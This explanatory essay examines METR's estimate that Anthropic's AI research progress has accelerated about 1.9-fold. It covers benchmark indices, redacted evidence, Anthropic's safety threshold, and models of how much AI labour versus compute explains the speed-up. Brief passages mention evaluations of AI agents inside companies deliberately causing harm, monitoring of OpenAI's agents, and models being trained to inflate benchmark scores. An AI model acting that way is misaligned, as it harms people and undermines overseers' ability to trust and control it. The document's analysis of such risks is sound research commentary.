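METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's largely internal version of the ECI. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with another model's public ECI, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Epoch AI warns that the slope of a trend in ECI points has no meaning by itself, and that only a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The 29 points a year that Anthropic's models gain are therefore meaningful only when compared with an earlier rate.

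To find the change, an analyst plots each model's ability against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen break. The acceleration is then

acceleration = slope after the break ÷ slope before the break

This ratio is very sensitive to errors near the break, because the same point ends one line and starts the other. In this invented example, a company's best model in October 2025 may have been 4 points better than its recorded score:

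| | With the recorded score | With the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in March 2024 | 120 | 120 |
| Ability in October 2025 | 144 | 148 |
| Ability in October 2026 | 173 | 173 |
| Points gained per year before the break | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Points gained per year after the break | 29 | 25 |
| Acceleration | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Raising one score by 4 points makes the early line steeper and the late line flatter. A real fit uses more models, so one wrong score matters less. But an error shared by all models from around the same time would have a similar effect.

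The ratio also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. The ECI's formula guarantees this only in the sense that, on any given test, ten more points of ability always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. It doesn't guarantee that gaining ten points takes the same amount of research at 130 as at 170. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such an index may tend to produce straight lines because people build new benchmarks in response to what models can do.

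### How much faster

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. At that pace, Anthropic's models gain in one year what used to take almost two. The table converts each of METR's figures into months of earlier progress:

| METR's estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
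| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2 | 24 |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty within one method, but not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and where to put the break. These choices matter more at the low end. At least one alternative analysis produced an acceleration of 1.1, which would be barely noticeable and which the interval excludes.

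METR based the judgement in the last row on all its evidence, including what readers can't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

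The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers' models are included is harder to interpret, and METR offers two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case the true acceleration would be smaller than 1.9, as in the invented example. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If competitors' scores exaggerated their models' ability during the earlier period, the old rate would look too fast, and 1.4 would understate the acceleration at Anthropic.

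The choice of baseline may explain part of the gap too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% speed-up in the growth of the best ECI scores in April 2024. That was about a month into METR's comparison period. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's show no such change until late 2025. An industry-wide baseline therefore includes a speed-up that Anthropic's own baseline lacks. Anthropic could have doubled its pace partly by catching up with a faster competitor. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as a reason its estimate may be too high.

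So Anthropic's scores have very probably risen faster since October 2025, but "twice as fast" is only the middle of a wide range.

### A general index as a measure of research output

Researchers in this field have previously tested whether models with high general scores are also good at research. METR instead uses the rate at which the general scores of Anthropic's models rise as a measure of how much Anthropic's research achieves, because the models are what that research produces.

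The trend in a company's AECI scores has a big advantage over measures of activity because it reflects all the bottlenecks at once. In the hypothetical company with ten researchers, AI wrote most of the code, but the researchers then waited for computers and the models improved no faster. A count of code or agents' working hours would have shown a large change there, while the trend in the models' scores would have stayed the same. The index also doesn't depend on employees' guesses about their own productivity, and it can keep rising after single tests saturate. Even if Model 2 were much better at research than its AECI score suggests, the index would still be useful for this purpose, because any better models that staff built with Model 2 would have higher scores.

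But the gain shows up late, because a new model takes time to train and researchers take time to learn how to use it well. The scores in October 2026 therefore partly reflect the tools that Anthropic's staff had months earlier.

The larger weakness is that the AECI mostly covers checkable tasks. METR says the link between faster progress on these tasks and broader ability in real work is uncertain. Suppose a simple average contains nine checkable tests for every open-ended one, and scores on all of them are rising at the same rate. If that rate doubled on the checkable tests and stayed the same on the open-ended ones, the average would rise 1.9 times as fast. The AECI isn't a simple average, but any index made mostly of one kind of task will mostly reflect progress on that kind.

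AI may also speed up research on checkable skills more than on other skills, because agents can run many training experiments and keep what works without waiting for a person to judge the results. An index of checkable tasks could then exaggerate how much automation is speeding up AI progress overall.

METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This could bias the estimate in either direction. If few tests are hard enough for the newest models, their scores depend on a small number of results and could be several points too high or too low. EconoTimes reports that METR is also concerned about overfitting, here meaning training that raises benchmark scores more than it raises real ability. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, some of the measured acceleration would not be real.

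### What unreleased models add

According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make this much harder to defend. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its smaller models, to METR's 1.9.

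Data on a company's newer internal models matter so much partly because the period after the break is short. A public graph has only about a year of models for estimating the new slope, and the company may already have newer ones internally. Adding a few newer models at the end of the line can change its slope considerably.

Some unreleased models don't have this effect. From METR's published graph, dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, both internal models, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. Most of the change must come from other internal models, including the later Model 4.

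dprkay also had an AI model redraw the graph under other assumptions. Allowing for both a jump and a change of slope gave an acceleration of 1.6 to 1.7. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. One straight line can't show this, because it averages over the whole period. If the rate were 1.5 times the old one for eight months and 2.7 times for the next four, the average would be 1.9, and "1.9 times as fast" would understate the current pace.

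Anyone can refit the trend in a published graph like this, but people without access to the unreleased models can't rerun the tests on them. Readers have to accept the scores that Anthropic and METR report for those models, and whether the graph shows one jump or a lasting change of pace depends on those scores.

### The 80% estimate and the missing evidence

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On one reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI's added contribution the rate would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share were only half, the factor would be about 1.3. The estimate of AI's effect therefore depends as much on this guess as on the measured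 acceleration.

EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role in the acceleration and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated speed-ups of up to 12×, because people had answered without much thought.

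AI systems working on their own also could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". If the 80% figure is right, most of the effect presumably comes from AI working under human direction.

Most of METR's best evidence for its conclusions is missing from the public version. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

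The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most serious loss for this question. They describe how much Anthropic's training methods have improved, separately from how much computing power it uses. If AI is speeding up research, better methods should arrive faster, and the estimates would show this before those methods led to higher benchmark scores. Readers and competitors could both use such an estimate to see how quickly Anthropic is finding improvements.

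Even interview quotations had central words redacted. dprkay cites one Anthropic researcher's published answer: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that at least one person inside prefers an explanation other than AI, but not which one. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them considers it the biggest factor.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

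METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether findings depended on the redacted material. Without these disclosures, readers would not know that the hidden evidence is important.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to the public version of that report, AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

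METR had also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was instead just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure acceleration that precisely. METR's main estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public wording was defensible, especially since Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, but it would also have been accurate if the acceleration were 1.3. In August, Benzinga reported only that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was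 moving twice as fast, so its readers couldn't know how close the company's estimate was to two.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR had raised a related objection in May, when its review of the February report said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The February report was mainly about whether a model could replace a researcher. By August the central question was how much faster the company was progressing, and a model that can't replace anyone could still more than double that pace.

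METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but disagreed about the warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and the safety policy, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed."

### Anthropic's threshold statement

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company either observes enough acceleration or expects it. Anthropic relied on expectation, citing future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

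The statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic could believe that its current acceleration is 1.7 and still expect it to pass 2 with the next model. The statement also doesn't show whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR thought plausible.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because if it waits for proof it will act late. Scores lag the research by months, and the tests saturate. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and details of Anthropic's forecasts were among the material the company had removed from METR's assessment.

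A threshold that depends on so much judgement also gives a company a lot of freedom. Commenting on the August report, Mowshowitz expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. In November Anthropic instead declared its threshold met, on the more cautious of the two permitted grounds, though it still decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient.

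### What readers can check

Readers can verify METR's findings to very different degrees:

| Finding | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models have improved faster since late 2025 | Public ECI scores | Very little |
| The acceleration is about 1.9 | METR's fit, using its published graph | Scores of unreleased models and most of the benchmarks |
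| AI causes about 80% of it | Some quotations from researchers | Most of the important evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | Almost nothing | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |
| Anthropic has met its threshold | That the company said so | The forecast behind the statement |

The first row is fairly solid because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal tests. nostalgebraist finds that the slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubles in the ordinary ECI, although the data are sparse and noisy. Lorica, who summarises METR's finding about bottlenecks, considers the central result significant despite its limits.

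Critics disagree about whether the redactions were justified. Naam calls them irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace, and argues that OpenAI has set a better standard by publishing data on its internal work. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He suggests that the US Congress demand the full version. Congress could then see the evidence without competitors getting it, though ordinary readers would still have to rely on others' judgement.

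### Other companies

There seems to be no comparable assessment of acceleration at another AI company. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, done by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. It lists no study of how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

The nearest equivalent with several companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. This requires examining internal models and how staff use them, but not measuring progress over time. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had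 withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

How much a company redacts seems to depend more on the subject than on its formal rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the best evidence. A company can discuss possible misbehaviour by its models without revealing how it trains them, but the evidence on research speed consists largely of the information competitors most want. OpenAI or Google might well ask for similar redactions.

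OpenAI and Google publish figures on how AI performs in their own work. These figures cover real tasks, while the AECI mostly does not, but each company collects and selects its own data, and no evaluator has used them to estimate acceleration. The public ECI can show whether the two companies' released models are improving faster. It can't include their unreleased models, and including such models raised the estimate at Anthropic. It also can't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff or computing power.

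## What faster benchmark progress says about its cause

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the change. The scores alone can't support that guess, because they can also rise faster due to a new training method, more computing power or more staff. And AI can take over much of the research while scores keep rising at their old pace.

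### Faster scores without automated research

Progress on general benchmarks sped up in 2024, when AI could do little research. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then compared the trends by fitting each one to earlier models and checking how well that trend predicted the scores of models from the next six months.

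A single straight line predicted scores best on WeirdML. On the other three measures, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate.

Research automation is an unlikely cause because of the timing. Experienced open-source developers were still slower with AI in METR's early-2025 trial, after the first reasoning models had come out, so AI was probably not yet making AI researchers much faster. Epoch AI points instead to changes in the models. Within a few months, companies trained models to write out their reasoning, gave them more computing power to answer each question and used more reinforcement learning. Because these changes happened at about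 the same time, we can't tell from the scores which mattered most.

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case, because Anthropic's researchers used AI heavily by the time the company announced the model in April 2026. On the AECI, it scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier leading models. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. It interviewed the people behind the main advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. The company kept the details secret, though it told outside reviewers more. It also argued that any help would have come from earlier models and so wouldn't show that Mythos Preview itself was dangerous. Redwood Research called this argument backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up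 even more.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers five explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, Anthropic could be catching up with its competitors, or it could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at the same rate. Models could also be learning general skills for long, independent work, or AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first three most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

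Claude Opus 4.7's result supports the idea that size mattered. Anthropic announced the model nine days after Mythos Preview, but it scored only about one point above the old trend. If all of Anthropic's research had suddenly sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless most of the work on it was already finished.

A very large model can also make automation look like the cause of higher scores when both result from the model's size. Suppose a company trains a model five times as large as its last one without any help from AI. The new model scores higher on benchmarks and then starts to write more of the company's code. On a chart, scores and automation would jump together.

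A single jump also makes the size of an acceleration hard to estimate. The slope of Anthropic's trend became 1.86 times as steep when it put the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as steep when it put the break at Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months after Opus 4.5. METR's later data, which include unreleased models, are much better evidence of a lasting change. But they show only that the faster pace continued, which could also happen if Anthropic kept finding better training methods without much help from AI.

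### Automation that only keeps up

Automation can also grow without speeding up progress, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first and each further improvement takes more work. Companies have kept up by hiring people and buying computers. If AI replaces some of that growth in effort, it can do a lot of research without making progress any faster.

In this invented example, a company keeps 100 researchers, and each year's progress takes twice as much labour as the last:

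| Year | Researchers needed without AI for normal progress | Speed-up from AI | Progress with AI | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 2× | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 4× | 1 | 0.25 |

The company's scores rise in a straight line, so its acceleration is exactly 1. Yet by the third year it would make only a quarter as much progress without AI. A steady trend therefore shows that progress is no faster than it used to be, but it doesn't rule out that progress would be much slower without AI.

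If partial automation is only making up for ideas getting harder to find, that may not last. Forethought, a research group, compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that progress, and found that the software probably improves faster. In its model, AI that could do all the research would more than make up for harder ideas, and progress would accelerate even without more computers. Because that result applies to full automation, we can't use it to estimate how long partial automation might only keep up.

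### From doubled progress back to researcher speed-up

Cotra starts by assuming that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress and asks how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation begins by dividing earlier progress into two parts. A share *s* came from training models with more and more computing power, and the rest came from research into better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, research has to supply all of the extra progress. With *r* as the factor by which research speeds up,

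*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* = 2

and therefore

*r* = (2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

Research must go 2.5 times as fast if a third of earlier progress came from training compute, and 3 times as fast if half did.

If labour and computing power for experiments count equally, research speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour, so a speedup of *r* requires *r*² times as much labour, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

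Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. A company that makes two years' progress in one year faces problems as hard as it would normally face after two years, but it has had only one year to hire, so AI has to make up for the missing year of hiring. If, for example, each year's progress normally takes 60% more labour than the last, the estimate rises from 6.25 to 6.25 × 1.6, or 10.

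The answer depends heavily on the acceleration at the start. The table replaces the 2 in the formula with other values that METR considers possible, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Acceleration | Labour needed if *s* is one-third | Labour needed if *s* is one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1× | 2.6× |
| 1.4 | 2.6× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 6.3× | 9× |
| 3 | 16× | 25× |

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.4 when all developers' models are included. If *s* is one-third, this requires research to go only 1.6 times as fast, which in turn requires labour to rise about 2.6 times. Lowering the acceleration from 2 to 1.4 therefore cuts the required speed-up by more than half. METR's range is consistent with anything from about 2× to 25×, so the 12× that Anthropic's staff reported only weakly supports Cotra's figure of 10×.

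The calculation also assumes that AI is the cause of the faster progress. It can't test this assumption, but its result can be compared with direct estimates of the speed-up from AI. Kwa put the speed-up from coding agents at about 2.5× in the spring of 2026, which is almost exactly enough to make overall progress 1.4 times as fast, but far too little to double it. Redwood Research guessed 1.55× in April, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. AI has improved since then and may explain more of the pace in the autumn, but METR's figure covers a whole year, including the months when AI helped less.

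Some informed people also expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either AI helped researchers more than Greenblatt thought, or something else contributed to the faster rise in scores.

### How much labour can do without more computers

Redwood Research gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and thinks that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is somewhat plausible. If a third of progress comes from training compute, the speed-up needed to double overall progress is:

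| Exponent on labour | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 5.3× |
| 0.5 | 6.3× |
| 0.3 | 21× |

According to Redwood Research, doubling progress takes a speed-up of about 8× in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's own estimate in April implied about 40×, or an exponent of about 0.25. If Anthropic was right, even a true 12× speed-up would make its progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The same survey answer could therefore be several times the speed-up needed for a doubling, or well short of it.

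Using an exponent also assumes that more labour always helps, however scarce computers are. But beyond a certain point, researchers may need more computers to go any faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers.

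Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a formula for research in which this number can vary. With equal weights on labour and computing power, and no extra computers, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed for research 1.6 times as fast | Labour needed for research 2.5 times as fast |
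|---|---|---|
| 2 (fairly easy to replace) | 2.3× | 4.7× |
| 1 (Cotra's case) | 2.6× | 6.3× |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 4× | Impossible |

In the last row, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of research, because they would still have to wait for experiments. AI alone could then raise overall progress to at most 1.7 times its old pace. If AI doubled Anthropic's progress, then computing power must limit research less than this row assumes, or researchers must have learned to get more from each experiment.

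Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to do this when its researchers get faster. Accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, can be used to estimate how much of a speedup comes from AI labour and how much from extra computers. If labour and experimental computing power both become 2.5 times as large as they would otherwise have been, research goes 2.5 times as fast and overall progress doubles. If only labour had grown, progress would have been about 1.44 times as fast, so AI by itself accounts for 44% of the increase. The extra computers by themselves account for 34%, and the remaining 22% requires both.

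But if the same company now lost its AI and kept the extra computers, it would lose 66% of the increase. So AI's share is 44% or 66%, depending on whether one adds AI to the old company or removes it from the new one. If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would be indirectly responsible for the whole increase.

Kwa says compute is growing threefold a year. If experimental compute would have grown at that rate anyway, this explanation requires it to have grown 7.5-fold over the year instead. A company could get some of the extra compute by moving chips from other work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Denain and Wu explain that the final training run comes after a long process of experiments, data generation and trial models. A company can expand that earlier work without making its final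 training runs larger.

Even the share *s* is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could shift by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions changed. Much of that progress may come from better data, which companies can partly buy. Some may come from a few methods that help much more in large training runs. If so, part of the gain depends on both research and computing power, and no single value of *s* can divide it between them.

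One-off improvements can also distort the calculation, which treats a year of faster gains as a year of faster research. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15.2 points a year and gained 29 last year, but 5.8 of those points came from one unusually good training method. Without that method, the gain would be 23.2 points and the acceleration about 1.5, which requires about half as much labour as an acceleration of 1.9. However, all progress consists of individual discoveries, and removing only the luckiest one would make any company look slower. It would be more useful to know whether large discoveries are arriving more often than before, but one year is too short to tell.

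### "Twice as fast" on which scale?

All of these calculations start with a ratio between two rates of progress, and that ratio depends on the scale used to measure AI ability. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, but AI ability has no unit that represents the same increase at every level.

The ECI's units come from its S-shaped formula, which uses a curve of the same shape for every test. Under this formula, an increase from 50% to 73% on a test counts as the same gain in ability as an increase from 73% to 88%. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. IQ has a similar problem, since the difference between 85 and 100 equals the difference between 130 and 145 only by convention.

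The choice can matter a great deal. Take a company whose best model scored 120 in March 2024, 144 in October 2025 and 173 in October 2026:

| How true ability relates to the score | Acceleration after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| It rises evenly with the score | 1.9 |
| It rises with the logarithm of the points above 100 | 1.0 |
| It doubles with every 10 points | 13 |

All three scales put the models in the same order. On one, progress didn't accelerate, and on another it became 13 times as fast.

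How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on the unit. METR's estimates rose from just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That single release added more hours than all earlier models put together, but only 1.3 doublings, a small part of the growth since 2019. Doublings seem more sensible to most people, but the data can't prove that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

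The ECI, time horizon and mathematics index all accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but their agreement doesn't rule out a shared measurement error. All three use similar tasks and a similar S-shaped curve, so they could all be distorted over the same part of the scale.

Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with the same type of formula and found no acceleration, so the formula doesn't automatically produce acceleration, although the WeirdML data are limited.

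The objection is also weaker against a sudden change than against a gradual one. Smoothly stretching a scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after any date by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, if the company's pace changed abruptly in October 2025, its progress just after the break would be 1.9 times as fast as just before on all three scales. The three answers in the table differ because they average over long periods in which the models moved to different parts of the scale.

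A sharp break in the trend is evidence of faster progress, whatever the right units are. To show one, a company needs many models from shortly before and after the break, all tested on the same benchmarks. Otherwise a change in the tests could look like a change in the models. If the pace instead rose gradually over a year, progress may still have sped up, but whether it became twice as fast depends on the choice of scale.

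Measures outside the benchmarks have their own units. Todd uses the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. But Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI and had become a larger part of the total, which would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company sped up. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company has for serving customers, so it is weak evidence about research.

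### Evidence that could separate the causes

Faster scores fit several causes, but each would leave different traces in a company's records:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Help from AI | Researchers get much faster with newer models, and scores speed up some months later | Measured speed-ups are too small |
| More computing power for experiments | Its growth sped up before the scores did | It grew at the old rate |
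| Larger training runs | The acceleration disappears among models trained with equal computing power | Models trained with equal computing power also improve faster |
| Hiring | The number of researchers grew much faster than before | Hiring continued at the old rate |
| One new training method | Scores jump once and then rise at the old pace | Scores keep rising faster after the method is in general use |

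**AI's help** is the easiest of these to study with an experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone tried to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight hours, a 1.8× speed-up.

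Because everyone in METR's pilot had AI, the method largely avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. Repeating the pilot with each new model would let evaluators compare researchers' speed-up with benchmark scores over time. If the speed-up grew several months before scores accelerated, there would be stronger evidence that AI caused the acceleration. But the pilot's 1.8× figure is the gain from one model to another, not the total gain from AI. It also counts only the hours people spent working, so a project that mostly waits for computers would gain less. The pilot's task was speeding up code, which is easy to check, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

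Anthropic could run a larger version of this experiment by withholding its newest model from a random selection of projects for a month. The experiment would cover choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as coding. It wouldn't measure acceleration directly, because all the projects contribute to the same few models. The company would have to estimate how much those models improve when projects run faster, and that estimate depends on the same uncertain exponents.

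Good records are enough to test whether computing power or hiring caused the acceleration. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. Hiring alone looks unlikely to explain a doubling, because with equal weights and *s* at one-third, the company would need more than six times as many researchers as it would have had at its old hiring rate. A smaller rise in staff could still explain part of the acceleration.

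**New methods** are harder to separate from AI's help, because AI may have helped to find them. A company could measure how much each of its main improvements contributes by retraining a small model without it. It would then have to work out how researchers found those improvements. Interviews like the ones Anthropic held about Mythos Preview can reveal whether AI suggested the central idea, but they are less likely to reveal that AI wrote routine code for hundreds of failed experiments, so that people reached the successful one months earlier. Records made during the work would be more reliable than memories for tracing that kind of help.

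AI companies hold nearly all of this evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that leading AI companies are best placed to track how much AI speeds up their research. They think outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They expect companies to hesitate to share these figures unless their competitors do too, and suggest an industry agreement or a government-organised information exchange.
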